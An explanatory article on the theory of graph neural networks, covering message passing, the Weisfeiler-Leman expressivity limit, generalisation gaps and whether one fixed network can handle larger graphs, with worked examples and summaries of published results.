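# How far graph neural networks generalise beyond their training graphs: expressivity, VC dimension and larger graphs

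## What a graph neural network computes, and three questions about its limits

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that takes a graph as its input. A graph is a set of nodes and a set of edges, each joining two nodes. A molecule is a graph with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, and road maps and social networks can also be described as graphs. In *Survey on Generalization Theory for Graph Neural Networks*, Vasileiou, Jegelka and colleagues (2025) list applications that include drug design, global weather forecasting and combinatorial optimisation, which is the search for the best of a finite but usually enormous number of arrangements, such as the shortest tour through a list of cities.

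The size of a graph, written n, is its number of nodes. In *From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks*, Yehudai, Fetaya and colleagues (2021) mention molecules of a few atoms, proteins with thousands of nodes, and social networks with anything from dozens of nodes to billions. A single GNN can process graphs of all these sizes. Correct answers for training are often harder to compute on large graphs. For example, labelling a large routing problem with its best tour requires solving the problem first. One could therefore train a GNN on small graphs and use it on large ones, but being able to process a larger graph does not guarantee correct answers on it.

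Nearly all graph neural networks are message-passing networks. Scarselli and colleagues published an early one in 2009. In *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017), Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues described several existing models of molecules as variants of one scheme, which they named message passing.

### One layer, worked by hand

Every node starts with a list of numbers, its node features. For an atom these might record the element and the charge. Where a dataset has no features, one can simply give every node the same value, say 1. A layer of the network then replaces each node's vector with a new one, in two steps. Aggregation combines the vectors of the node's neighbours into a single vector, using a function that ignores their order: the sum, the mean, or the largest value in each coordinate. The update then combines this result with the node's own previous vector.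 Writing h(v, t) for the vector of node v after t layers:

h(v, t) = UPDATE( h(v, t−1), AGGREGATE{ h(u, t−1) : u is a neighbour of v } )

Both functions may contain weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and all nodes share the same weights within a layer. In the simplest useful version each node carries one number, and a layer has three weights:

new value = max(0, w₁ × own value + w₂ × sum of neighbours' values + b)

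The outer function, max(0, ·), is the rectified linear unit or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero.

Take a path of three nodes, A–B–C, with features 1, 0 and 3, and set w₁ = 1, w₂ = 2 and b = −2. Node A has one neighbour, B, so its new value is max(0, 1 + 2×0 − 2) = max(0, −1) = 0. Node B has two neighbours, whose values sum to 4, so its new value is 0 + 2×4 − 2 = 6. Node C gets 3 + 2×0 − 2 = 1. A second layer repeats the procedure on these new values. It would normally have its own weights, but this example reuses the same ones.

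| Node | Feature | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 11 |

If C's feature changes from 3 to 4, A still has the value 0 after one layer, because A and C share no edge. But B's value after one layer is 8 instead of 6, and A's value after two layers is 14 instead of 10. Information moves one edge per layer, so after t layers a node's vector depends only on nodes at most t edges away. The vector need not record everything about that neighbourhood, because summing discards information. The 1-WL test, a classical procedure for comparing graphs, determines exactly how much can be kept.

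After the last layer, a network doing node-level prediction applies a final function to each node's vector separately, giving one answer per node, such as each town's distance from a depot. Graph-level prediction needs one answer for the whole graph, so a readout first combines all the node vectors into one, again with a function that ignores order. For the path above, a sum readout gives 10 + 6 + 11 = 27, a mean readout gives 9, and a max readout gives 11.

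The choice of sum, mean or maximum affects how the output changes with graph size. If two separate copies of the path are treated as one graph of six nodes, the sum doubles to 54, while the mean and the maximum do not change. The sum therefore suits a quantity that should double, such as the number of edges, and the maximum suits one that should not, such as the largest number of neighbours of any node.

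### Why the same weights run on any graph

An ordinary feedforward network has a separate weight for every entry of its input, so a network built for 100 inputs cannot take 101. A message-passing layer can take a graph of any size, because it applies the same small function at each node and a sum accepts any number of terms. The layer above has three weights whether the path has three nodes or three million. With longer node vectors the weights become matrices, whose dimensions depend on the length of the vectors and not on n. *Generalization Analysis of Message Passing Neural Networks on Large Random Graphs* (2022) makes this explicit by defining the network without reference to a graph, then applying it to one.

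*On Transferring Transferability* (Levin, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes one fixed set of weights as defining a sequence of functions, f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, one for each input size. Training on graphs of up to 50 nodes adjusts the weights using only the first fifty functions. The same weights also determine the functions for larger graphs, but training does not guarantee that those functions perform well.

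The network might fail on larger graphs because its update functions can receive larger sums than they did in training. Suppose no node in the training graphs has more than four neighbours and no feature exceeds 3. Then the sums that reach the first update function never exceed 12. In a larger graph, a node might have a hundred neighbours, and the same function could receive a sum of up to 300. It would still return a number, but no training example tested its output on sums above 12.

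### Training sample, distribution and generalisation gap

The standard account of learning starts from a probability distribution P over pairs (G, y), where G is a graph and y its correct label. The learner does not know P. It has a training sample of N pairs, drawn independently from P, and a loss function that measures how wrong a prediction is, such as the squared difference between prediction and label. Two averages matter:

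- The empirical loss of a network f is its average loss over the training sample, (1/N) Σ loss(f(Gᵢ), yᵢ).
- The expected loss of f is its average loss over the whole distribution P.

Training reduces the empirical loss because the expected loss over the distribution cannot be computed. The generalisation gap is the absolute difference between the two losses. A network with an average error of 0.02 on its training molecules and 0.05 over the distribution has a gap of 0.03.

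If a network is fixed before the sample is drawn, the gap should shrink as the sample grows, because the average of many independent draws approaches its expectation. Vasileiou and colleagues explain that this argument fails for a trained network. Its weights were chosen using the same sample, so its errors there no longer fairly represent its expected error. One standard solution is to bound the gap for every network in a class at once. This bound loosens as the class gets richer, and the VC dimension is one measure of that richness.

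The definition is less settled for node-level prediction, because it is not obvious what to draw from P. Some researchers draw a graph, a node in it and the node's label together. Others fix a single graph and draw nodes from it as if they were independent, which is implausible when nodes exchange messages. A third group drops the unknown distribution, randomly splits the nodes of one known graph into labelled and unlabelled sets, and bounds the error on the unlabelled set.

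The standard definitions assume that the graphs people will use the network on come from the same distribution P as the training graphs. These graphs can vary in size. If P mixes graphs of 10 nodes with graphs of 1,000, a bound on the gap covers the mixture, but only on average. If one graph in a thousand is large, getting every large graph wrong adds only 0.001 to a classifier's expected error rate.

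The generalisation gap does not limit the error on test graphs larger than any that P can produce. If P produces only graphs of up to 50 nodes, the expected loss averages over those graphs alone, so the gap can be zero whatever the error on larger graphs. Drawing more training graphs from P does not help. A difference between the training and test distributions is called distribution shift, and the case where the test inputs lie outside the range of the training inputs is called extrapolation. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) defines the extrapolation error as the expected loss over a distribution that lies wholly outside the range of the training data. This error can be measured, but bounding it from the training sample requires a further assumption, either that small and large graphs resemble each other in the respects that matter, or that the form of the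 network restricts what it can do where there are no data.

In *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?*, Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026) find that analyses of how networks learn algorithms from data mostly give guarantees for the training distribution and few results about larger graphs.

In practice, performance can drop considerably even when the test graphs are only modestly larger than the training graphs. *Solving Max-Cut to Global Optimality via Feasibility-Preserving Graph Neural Networks* (2026) tests this on Max-Cut, the problem of splitting the nodes of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. The training graphs had 100 nodes. The better of two networks had a relative gap in the objective, the quantity to optimise, of 0.6% on test graphs of that size, 2.5% at 150 nodes and 4.1% at 200 nodes. The graphs were random, with each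 possible edge present with probability 0.1, so the average node had about 10 neighbours in the smallest graphs and about 20 in the largest. The experiment therefore changed both the number of nodes and the number of neighbours per node.

### Three questions

The survey by Jegelka (2022), *Theory of Graph Neural Networks*, divides the theory into representation, generalisation, and generalisation under distribution shift. For larger graphs in particular, the division comes to this:

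1. Representation: is there any setting of the weights with which the network computes the desired function? Training plays no part in this, and the usual name for the subject is expressivity.
2. Sampling: does a training sample of a given size determine the function well enough that the trained network is also right on new graphs from the same distribution?
3. Size: is the trained network still right on graphs larger than any in training?

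Computing a function on graphs of every size may require a different network for each size. Nerem, Black and colleagues (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Random-Feature MPNNs Across Graph Sizes*, point out that size generalisation requires a single network that can compute the function at all sizes, and that the existence of such a network does not guarantee generalisation.

A network can have a small generalisation gap and still be unable to represent its target. Suppose every node has the feature 1, the network uses the mean for both aggregation and readout, and the target is the number of edges. Every node with a neighbour gets the same value, so the network outputs the same constant for every graph without isolated nodes. With a reasonably large training sample, that constant has about the same average error on the training graphs as on new graphs from the same distribution, so the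 gap is small.

Edge counting with sums shows the opposite combination, and Yehudai and colleagues work it out in full. Again every node has the feature 1. The network has one layer with weights w₁, w₂ and b, without the cut-off at zero, and a sum readout. A node with k neighbours gets the value w₁ + k·w₂ + b. Summing over a graph with n nodes and m edges, and using the fact that each edge contributes to the neighbour counts of two nodes, gives the output

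n(w₁ + b) + 2m·w₂

With w₁ + b = 0 and w₂ = 1/2, this equals m, the right answer, on graphs of every size. So the answer to the representation question is yes.

Now suppose that the training graphs have between 5 and 50 nodes and that every node has exactly four neighbours, so m = 2n. The output is then correct whenever (w₁ + b) + 4w₂ = 2, and infinitely many settings satisfy that. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, moves to the solution nearest its starting point. From w₁ = w₂ = b = 0 it arrives at w₁ = b = 1/9 and w₂ = 4/9. This network makes no error on the training sample or on any further graph from the same distribution, so the gap is zero. It is also right on a graph of 100 nodes if each node still has four neighbours. But on a graph of 100 nodes with ten neighbours each, which has 500 edges, it returns about 467. The error grows as the graphs become denser. Yehudai and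 colleagues show that gradient descent from a random starting point also misses the fully correct weights with probability 1. The common penalty on the sum of squared weights does not help, because here the faulty solution has the smaller sum, 2/9 against 1/4 for the correct weights. A penalty on absolute values would favour the correct weights in this example, though not for very sparse graphs.

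The failure came from the number of neighbours, not from n itself. Later, *d*-patterns, which describe a node's surroundings, make this precise. Adding one small graph of a different density, the three-node path, to the training sample fixes the failure. The path has two edges, so the weights must also satisfy 3(w₁ + b) + 4w₂ = 2, and the only solution to both equations is w₁ + b = 0 and w₂ = 1/2. This fix relies on the network being a single linear layer. Yehudai and colleagues found that networks with several non-linear layers could still learn a solution that failed at other sizes, even when trained on a wide variety of sizes.

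## What message passing cannot tell apart

Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the nodes of one turns it into the other. A message-passing network always gives isomorphic graphs the same output, because neither the aggregation nor the readout depends on the names or order of the nodes. It also gives the same output to some graphs that are not isomorphic, whatever its weights. A colouring procedure that Weisfeiler and Leman published in 1968 identifies these graphs.

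### The 1-WL test

In the one-dimensional Weisfeiler-Leman test, or 1-WL, every node starts with a colour that stands for its features. If there are no features, all nodes start with the same colour. Each round then recolours every node v by the rule

c(v, t) = RELABEL( c(v, t−1), {{ c(u, t−1) : u is a neighbour of v }} )

The double braces denote a multiset, a collection in which order does not matter but repeats count. RELABEL is injective, meaning it never gives two different inputs the same colour. To compare two graphs, the procedure applies the rule to both and counts the nodes of each colour after every round. If the counts ever differ, the graphs are not isomorphic. The procedure stops when a round adds no new distinctions between nodes, because later rounds would add none either. This takes at most n rounds. If the counts are still equal at that point, the graphs may or may not be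 isomorphic.

Take a path of five nodes, and compare it with a triangle plus a separate edge. Both graphs have five nodes and four edges.

| Round | Path of five nodes | Triangle and separate edge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 grey | 5 grey |
| 1 | 2 red (one neighbour), 3 blue (two neighbours) | 2 red, 3 blue |
| 2 | 2 red with a blue neighbour; 2 blue with one red and one blue neighbour; 1 blue with two blue neighbours | 2 red with a red neighbour; 3 blue with two blue neighbours |

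The counts agree after one round and differ after two, so 1-WL separates the graphs.

Two separate triangles and a single six-node cycle both have six nodes and six edges. Every node starts grey and has two grey neighbours, so in every round RELABEL receives the same input at all twelve nodes and returns the same colour. The procedure stops with six nodes of one colour in each graph, although one graph contains two triangles and the other contains none. The same happens to any two featureless graphs of equal size where every node in both graphs has the same number of neighbours.

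Such failures are rare among random graphs. *Weisfeiler and Leman go Machine Learning* (Morris, Lipman and colleagues, 2023) cites a 1980 theorem that if a graph is drawn uniformly from all graphs on n nodes, then with probability above 1 − (1/n)^(1/7) all its nodes have different colours after only two rounds. The test also distinguishes any two trees that are not isomorphic. But real graphs are not uniform random graphs, and the test fails to distinguish some real molecules, such as decalin, which has two six-carbon rings that share an edge, and bicyclopentyl, which has two five-carbon rings joined by a bond. Both have the formula C₁₀H₁₈. Each has two carbons where the rings meet, four next to those, and four further out. Carbons in the same position have matching neighbourhoods in the two molecules, so the colour counts never differ.

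### Why no choice of weights helps

Message passing has the same form as the 1-WL rule, with vectors in place of colours and trainable functions in place of RELABEL. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, and Morris, Ritzert and colleagues (2018), in *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Neural*, turned this resemblance into a theorem with two halves:

1. If 1-WL does not separate two graphs, no message-passing network separates them, with any number of layers and any weights.
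2. With suitable functions and enough layers, a message-passing network separates every pair of graphs that 1-WL separates.

The upper limit holds because two nodes with the same colour after t rounds also have the same vector after t layers, whether or not they lie in the same graph. The proof is by induction on t. At t = 0 the claim holds because the colours stand for the features. Suppose it holds at t, and let u and v have the same colour after t + 1 rounds. Since RELABEL is injective, u and v had the same colour at round t, and their neighbours had the same multiset of colours. By assumption, u and v then have the same vector at layer t, and their neighbours have the same multiset of vectors. The next layer applies the same aggregation and update at both nodes, so u and v also have the same vector after t + 1 layers.

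A node's vector is therefore a function of its colour. If two graphs have equal colour counts, they have the same multiset of node vectors, and a readout that ignores order returns the same result for both. This holds for any weights, vector length and training data, so more training cannot help a network tell two triangles from a hexagon.

The limit also applies to node-level prediction. Morris and colleagues point out that all seven nodes get the same colour in a graph made of a triangle and a separate four-node cycle, so no message-passing network can identify which nodes lie in a triangle.

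### Matching the test with sums

The other half of the theorem assumes that the aggregation, update and readout are all injective. The induction then also works in reverse, so different colours give different vectors and the network separates any graphs that 1-WL separates.

A sum can be injective if the network encodes the features suitably before adding them. For example, if there are three possible features, a, b and c, and no node has more than nine neighbours, the network can encode the features as 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. A node with two a-neighbours and one c-neighbour then gets the sum 0.201, whose digits give the count of each feature. The proof by Xu and colleagues uses this encoding with a general base in place of 10. It also assumes a limit on the number of neighbours. Without that limit, ten b-neighbours in the example would give 0.1, the same sum as one a-neighbour.

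Means and maxima lose information under any encoding. The neighbourhoods {a, b} and {a, a, b, b} have the same mean, because the mean depends only on proportions. The maximum depends only on which features occur, so it is the same for {a, b} and {a, a, b}. Sums also fail without a good encoding. Suppose a layer multiplies each neighbour's value by a weight, with no added constant, applies the ReLU and adds the results. Five neighbours of value 1 then always give the same total as two neighbours of values 2 and 3. Because all the values are positive, the ReLU keeps every term or removes every term, so both totals are 5 times the weight or both are 0.

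Xu and colleagues therefore put a small feedforward network with a hidden layer, called a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, into each update. They named the design the Graph Isomorphism Network (GIN):

new vector = MLP( (1 + ε) × own vector + sum of neighbours' vectors )

The number ε keeps a node's own vector distinct from its neighbours'. Without it, a node with feature a and one neighbour with feature b would get the same sum as a node with feature b and one neighbour with feature a.

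They compared GIN with weaker variants on nine graph-classification datasets, four from biology and chemistry and five from social networks. GIN fitted the training data almost perfectly on nearly all of them, while variants that used means or maxima, or had no hidden layer, often fitted poorly. The clearest test was on two sets of Reddit discussion threads. In these graphs the nodes are users, and every node had the same feature. The networks with means could therefore only return a constant, like the mean-based network in the edge-counting example. They scored 50.0% on the two-class set and 20.0% on the five-class set, which is exactly chance. GIN with ε fixed at 0 scored 92.4% and 57.5%. When each node's number of neighbours was supplied as a feature, the mean variant rose to 71.2% and 41.3%, still well behind GIN.

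The theorem's claim that GNNs can reach the upper limit depends on conditions that the limit itself does not. It assumes that features come from a countable set, such as atom types. If there are infinitely many possible features, an MLP may not be able to approximate the encoding and keep it injective, according to *A Survey on The Expressive Power of Graph Neural Networks* (2020). With real-valued features such as charges or distances, a node needs as many different aggregation functions as it has neighbours, rather than just one, according to a result described in *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021).

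### Properties that message passing cannot decide

The hexagon example rules out triangle detection. Garg, Jegelka and Jaakkola (2020), in *Generalization and Representational Limits of Graph Neural Networks*, extended the list to several standard properties of graphs. Their main example replaces the triangles with four-node cycles and compares two of these with one eight-node cycle. Every node again has two neighbours, so the outputs agree, but the graphs differ in five respects:

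| Property | Two 4-cycles | One 8-cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Girth (length of the shortest cycle) | 4 | 8 |
| Circumference (length of the longest cycle) | 4 | 8 |
| Number of cycles | 2 | 1 |
| Diameter (largest distance between two nodes) | infinite | 4 |
| Radius (smallest distance within which some node reaches all others) | infinite | 4 |

For cliques, sets of nodes all joined to one another, they paired two separate four-node cliques with an eight-node graph that contains no four-node clique but in which every node also has three neighbours. Jegelka adds that message passing cannot count the copies of a connected pattern of three or more nodes unless the pattern is a star, meaning one central node joined to several others. Stars can be counted from each node's number of neighbours, since a node with k neighbours is the centre of k(k−1)/2 three-node stars.

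The table's infinite entries come from disconnected graphs, but the diameter and radius results also hold for connected ones. One example pairs the graph formed by a cube's corners and edges with an eight-node cycle in which an extra edge joins each node to the one opposite. Both graphs are connected and have eight nodes with three neighbours each, so 1-WL does not separate them. The diameter and radius are both 3 in the cube and both 2 in the other graph. Decalin and bicyclopentyl are a connected example for the three cycle properties. Decalin's shortest cycle has length 6, its longest has length 10, and it contains three cycles. The corresponding values for bicyclopentyl are 5, 5 and 2.

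By Garg and colleagues' definition, a network decides a property if it gives different outputs to any two graphs that differ in that property, so one pair with equal outputs is enough to show that it cannot decide the property. The results therefore do not imply that a network gets the diameter wrong on many graphs. A network might predict girth correctly on every graph in a dataset, provided that no two graphs in it have equal colour counts and different girths. But training cannot help a network separate a pair that message passing cannot tell apart. If the task is to say which graphs contain a triangle, its accuracy on the two triangles and the hexagon together is at most one half.

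### Port numbers and bond angles

Message passing is limited partly because a node treats its neighbours as interchangeable. One remedy is to number each node's edges 1, 2, 3 and so on, which is called a port numbering, and to include in every message its edge's number at each end.

Whether port numbers help depends on the numbering. If the two ends of each edge in the hexagon have the same number, edges numbered 1 and edges numbered 2 alternate around the cycle. A triangle cannot be numbered this way, because its three nodes do not divide into pairs. Some node in each triangle must have a port 1 that leads to a port 2, and a network that receives port numbers can detect this. But if port 1 leads clockwise and port 2 anticlockwise in all the cycles, every node in both graphs has a port 1 that leads to a port 2 and a port 2 that leads to a port 1, and the outputs agree again. Garg and colleagues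 proved that for every property on their list, there are two graphs that differ in that property but that a network of this kind cannot tell apart under some valid numbering. Another drawback is that the numbering is not part of the graph, so the same hexagon can get different outputs under two numberings.

Geometry is a less arbitrary source of extra information. DimeNet, a network for molecules, uses the lengths of edges and the angles between them. It can separate the graphs when they are drawn in the plane as regular polygons, because the angles are 90 degrees in the four-node cycles and 135 degrees in the eight-node cycle. Garg and colleagues instead placed the graphs on a cube, with the two four-node cycles on opposite faces and the eight-node cycle running along the cube's edges through all eight corners. In both arrangements, every edge has the same length and every angle is 90 degrees,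 so DimeNet's outputs are equal. It therefore cannot determine girth, circumference, diameter, radius or the number of cycles, even with a port numbering added.

Garg and colleagues proposed a further design that also uses the angles between neighbouring planes. Four successive nodes on a face of the cube lie in one plane, whereas the eight-node cycle turns out of the plane, so the angles separate the pair. They did not show that the design decides the properties in general.

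### Designs beyond 1-WL, and what they cost

The most systematic way past the limit is to colour groups of nodes instead of single nodes. The k-dimensional test, k-WL, gives a colour to every ordered list of k nodes. The starting colour records which entries are the same node and which are joined by an edge. Each round updates a list's colour from the colours of all lists that differ from it in one position. With k = 3, the test separates a graph of two separate triangles from a hexagon before the first update, because twelve ordered lists in the first graph form a triangle and none in the second do.

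Authors number this hierarchy in two ways. In the version just described, 2-WL is no stronger than 1-WL, and each later step is strictly stronger than the one before. The "folklore" version combines the colours slightly differently, and its dimension 2 is as strong as 3-WL. For every k there are two non-isomorphic graphs, with a number of nodes proportional to k, that k-WL does not separate. But dimension 3 of the folklore version identifies every planar graph (one that can be drawn without crossing edges), and this covers a large portion of molecules.

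The computation required grows quickly with graph size. A graph of 39 nodes, the average in the PROTEINS dataset that Xu and colleagues used, has about 59,000 ordered triples, and one of 508 nodes, about the average in the larger Reddit dataset, has 131 million. For fixed k, the folklore test takes time of order n^(k+1) log n, while 1-WL takes time almost proportional to the number of nodes and edges.

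In their 2018 paper, Morris and colleagues built networks on k-WL and reduced the computation by using unordered sets of nodes instead of ordered lists, and by passing messages only between sets that share all but one node and whose differing nodes are adjacent. The restriction to adjacent nodes also loses some of k-WL's ability to tell graphs apart. They tested the approach on QM9, a dataset of 133,385 small molecules with twelve properties to predict. A network that combined single nodes, pairs and triples reduced the average error by 54% compared with ordinary message passing. The error fell by 98% for the enthalpy but did not fall for the energy of the highest occupied orbital. The ordinary network still had a higher error when extra layers gave it as many weights. The gains were slight on seven smaller classification datasets.

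Two later designs aim to keep this power while using fewer computing resources. Morris and Rattan (2019), in *Weisfeiler and Leman go sparse*, update each list from only a subset of its neighbouring lists. One of their variants separates strictly more graphs than the original algorithm, and the experiments showed much shorter running times and less overfitting. Jegelka describes a network with the power of 3-WL that stores vectors only for pairs of nodes and combines them by matrix multiplication. Matrix multiplication can find triangles because, if A is the table with a 1 for every pair of adjacent nodes, each entry of A × A counts the two-step routes between two nodes, and a two-step route between adjacent nodes closes a triangle.

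Subgraph methods run the ordinary network on many altered copies of the graph. Deleting one node from the two triangles leaves a triangle and an edge, while deleting one from the hexagon leaves a path of five nodes. The first table shows these two smaller graphs, which 1-WL separates in two rounds. Running the network on every copy with one node missing multiplies the work by n. The method can also be applied recursively, deleting a node and then another from what remains. With suitable settings, this counts any pattern of bounded size, but k levels of recursion require work of order n^k.

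Random node features are the option that takes the least computation. Each node receives a random number in addition to its features, so that no two nodes look alike. In a triangle, a node's own number can return to it after three steps, but in a hexagon it cannot, because every route back to the start has an even number of steps. By a theorem in Jegelka's survey, a message-passing network with random features and a global readout can approximate any function on graphs of a given size n, to any accuracy and with any probability below 1. However, the output varies from one draw to the next, and training has to make the network insensitive to the particular numbers. The theorem does not cover using the same network on graphs of other sizes.

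In practice, methods that need less computation have been used more. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) reports that the computation required has so far kept networks on tuples of nodes from being widely adopted, and describes adding random or positional features and running the network on subgraphs as more practical.

### How much the limit matters on real datasets

Counterexamples such as the hexagon might be too rare to matter. Zopf (2022), in *1-WL Expressiveness Is (Almost) All You Need*, checked this on eleven datasets that researchers had used to promote more expressive networks. He removed isomorphic duplicates, which no reasonable model can separate, and computed the share of the remaining graphs that 1-WL separates from all others in the dataset. After one round the share was 100% in eight datasets and above 94% in two more. In MUTAG, a set of 188 molecules,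 it was 32% after one round and 96% after three. The highest accuracy that any 1-WL-limited model could reach was often close to 100%.

His figures also help explain why none of Xu and colleagues' networks could fit the IMDB-BINARY training set perfectly. Only 42% of the graphs in that dataset are unique, so the cause is probably duplicates with different labels, which would prevent a perfect fit by any network, however expressive. Xu and colleagues took the result as agreeing with the 1-WL limit, but 1-WL separates all the non-isomorphic graphs in the dataset.

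The same comparison casts doubt on how much the more expressive networks gained from their expressivity. On NCI1, a dataset of chemical compounds, three rounds of 1-WL identify every unique graph, yet the network on pairs and triples scored 76.2%, against 74.3% for ordinary message passing with three layers. The task did not require separating graphs that 1-WL cannot tell apart, so the larger structures may have helped by making useful patterns easier to learn.

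Subramonian, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Measurement Modeling*, also audited benchmarks and found that in many of them 1-WL separates effectively all non-isomorphic graphs and nodes. They suggested that either k-WL is the wrong measure for a given task or the benchmarks are too easy to test expressivity. Of the 18 practitioners they surveyed, ten thought that an expressive network should give similar graphs proportionately similar vectors, and eight did not. The k-WL tests do not guarantee this, because they test only whether two graphs differ.

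These audits weaken the case for computationally heavy architectures on the common benchmarks, but they don't affect the theorem. Separating every graph in a dataset also doesn't ensure that a model generalises. If each graph has a unique colour count, the model could memorise the labels, which wouldn't help on new graphs. However, a task that depends on triangles or ring sizes can require distinctions that message passing cannot make, as the two C₁₀H₁₈ molecules show.

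A position paper by Morris, Frasca and colleagues (2024), *Future Directions in the Theory of Graph Machine Learning*, argues that the field has relied too heavily on the 1-WL comparison. The 1-WL test shows only whether it can tell two graphs apart, not how similar they are. Several networks match 1-WL exactly and therefore separate the same graphs, but they perform differently, and which is best varies with the task. The equivalence also holds only for particular aggregation and activation functions, and practitioners use many others. The paper argues for a theory that covers expressivity, generalisation and the behaviour of gradient descent together.

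One of its criticisms that matters directly for larger graphs is that most expressivity results are non-uniform, meaning that they allow a different network for each graph size. For example, the half of the 1-WL theorem that shows networks can match the test is non-uniform, because the sum encoding needs a larger base when a node has too many neighbours for the current one.

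## Whether one fixed network can serve graphs of every size

Larger graphs require more layers as well as a larger base for the sum encoding. A network with L layers can match at most L rounds of 1-WL, and the number of rounds needed can grow with the graph. On a path of 10 nodes, 1-WL separates the two end nodes from the rest in the first round and one more pair in each later round, so it needs four rounds to reach its final colouring. On a path of 1,000 nodes it needs 499.

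The usual 1-WL theorem therefore provides only the first of these two kinds of expressivity, and a user of larger graphs needs the second:

- Non-uniform expressivity: for every n, there is a network that computes the function on graphs of n nodes.
- Uniform expressivity: there is one network that computes the function on graphs of n nodes, for every n.

Rosenbluth, Toenshoff and Grohe (2023), in *Some Might Say All You Need Is Sum*, note that some non-uniform proofs require the network to grow exponentially with the graph size n. They add that if only non-uniform expressivity holds, a network may be ineffective on graphs larger than those well represented in its training data, and may have to be retrained on large graphs whenever the size increases.

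### Questions that one network can answer at every size

*The Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks* (Barceló, Kostylev and colleagues, 2020) considers yes-or-no questions about a node in graphs whose nodes have colours from a finite list. The questions must be expressible in first-order logic, using "there is a node such that", "and", "not", and statements about colours and edges. The paper proves that a single message-passing network without a global readout can answer such a question correctly on every graph if and only if the question can be expressed in graded modal logic. This logic starts from the colours and allows "not", "and", and "at least N neighbours have property P", where P is itself a statement of the logic.

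The construction gives each node one number per part of the question, equal to 1 if that part is true of the node and 0 if not. For example, suppose the question is whether a node is red and has at least two blue neighbours. Let clip(x) be x limited to the range 0 to 1, and let s be the sum of the neighbours' "blue" entries. Then clip(s − 1) is 0 if s is 0 or 1, and 1 if s is 2 or more. A second step, clip(red + that result − 1), gives 1 only if both parts are true. The number of layers depends on how deeply the question nests one neighbour condition inside another, not on the size of the graph. The network avoids the growing base because it can store whether the number of neighbours reaches a threshold without storing the exact number.

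Some simple questions fall outside this logic, such as whether a node is red and the graph contains a green node anywhere. In a chain of L + 2 red nodes, the right answer for the first node is no. Recolouring the last node green changes the right answer to yes, but that node is L + 1 steps away, so a network with L layers computes the same vector for the first node in both cases and must get one of them wrong. If the green node lies in a separate component, no number of layers helps.

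The remedy is a global readout in every layer, which gives each update the sum of all node vectors in the graph. Barceló and colleagues proved that, for each question in C2, one such network can answer it. C2 is first-order logic with only two variables, extended so that it can express "at least N nodes". 1-WL gives two nodes the same colour exactly when they satisfy the same C2 formulas. *Aggregate-Combine-Readout GNNs Are More Expressive Than Logic C2* (2025) settled an open question by showing that these networks can also answer some first-order questions outside C2. Funk and Kojelis (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Expressive Power of GNNs with Global Readout*, found that sums alone are enough for this, but that the extra power disappears on graphs with a bounded number of neighbours per node, however large those graphs are.

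Barceló and colleagues also tested whether training finds the networks that the theorem shows to exist. They trained on 5,000 graphs of at most about 100 nodes and tested on graphs of similar size and on larger ones. The simplest task was to decide whether a node is red and the graph contains a blue node. A single layer with a readout scored 100% on both test sets. On path-shaped graphs, seven layers without a readout scored about 89% at the training size and 90% on larger graphs, where answering "no" everywhere would give about 80%. The harder tasks depended on how many nodes outside a node's neighbourhood have a property, with this condition nested inside itself. With two levels of nesting, the best network with readouts scored 90% at the training size and 84% on larger graphs. With three levels, the best scores were 80% and 75%. Guessing would give about 50% on these tasks. More layers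 brought no significant improvement, although some network of this kind solves all these tasks exactly at every size.

### Sums, means and maxima when size has no limit

The previous section ranked sums above means and maxima for telling graphs apart. That ranking is a non-uniform result, and Rosenbluth and colleagues showed that it fails for uniform expressivity.

Sums still have one clear advantage over means and maxima. On a star with k leaves and no features, a sum at the centre gives k. A network that uses only means or only maxima cannot approximate k on all stars, because its output at the centre stays below a bound that doesn't depend on k.

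If every leaf of a star with k leaves has the feature c and the centre must output c, taking a mean or maximum gives the answer directly. A sum gives k × c, which the network would have to divide by k. ReLU networks compute piecewise linear functions, and no such function performs this division for all k and c. Rosenbluth and colleagues proved that no sum network approximates this target. If all features lie between 0 and 1, a sum network can approximate any mean or max network, but its required size grows with the accuracy and exponentially with the depth of the network being approximated.

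The problem also arises without features. Suppose a centre is joined to k middle nodes, each middle node is joined to the same c outer nodes, and the network must output c at the centre. Each middle node can count its neighbours with a sum, which gives c + 1, and the centre can then take the mean and subtract 1. If the network uses only sums, the centre always receives k identical messages, so their total again contains a factor of k.

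Experiments on both kinds of graph, with k and c up to 100 in training and up to 1,000 in testing, agreed with the theorems. On the stars with features, the mean network's relative error stayed below 0.0001. The sum network's relative error was about 1 at k = 500, no better than always returning 0, even for values of c seen in training. On the featureless graphs, the combination of sum and mean had an error of about 0.1 at k = 500, which was much better than sums alone but still far from the exact solution that exists.

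A fixed network that combines sums, means and maxima still cannot determine whether a node has an odd number of neighbours on stars of every size, because its output at the centre of a star with k leaves is a function of k with a bounded number of polynomial pieces. For networks that use only maxima, uniform and non-uniform expressivity are the same. *Logical Characterizations of GNNs with Mean Aggregation* (2025) shows that both match plain modal logic, which cannot count.

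### What lies more than L steps away

Suppose a network must compute each node's distance from a marked source node. If the source is at one end of a 10-node path, the farthest node is nine steps away, so with nine layers every node's vector can contain the right answer.

On a path of 1,000 nodes, only the source and the nine nodes nearest to it can have vectors that reflect the mark. The vectors of the last nine nodes can reflect the far end of the path. The other 981 nodes have identical surroundings, so they get identical vectors, although their distances from the source range from 10 to 990. The best single answer for them is 500, which is off by 245 steps on average. A global readout doesn't help, because it adds the same numbers to every node's vector.

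The same problem arises with connectivity. If the edge between nodes 500 and 501 is removed, node 300 has a route to the source and node 700 doesn't, but their vectors are equal, so the network can't tell which one is connected. Pflueger, Tena Cucala and Kostylev, in *Recurrent Graph Neural Networks and Their Connections to Bisimulation and Logic*, name reachability of a labelled node as a simple question that no fixed number of layers can answer.

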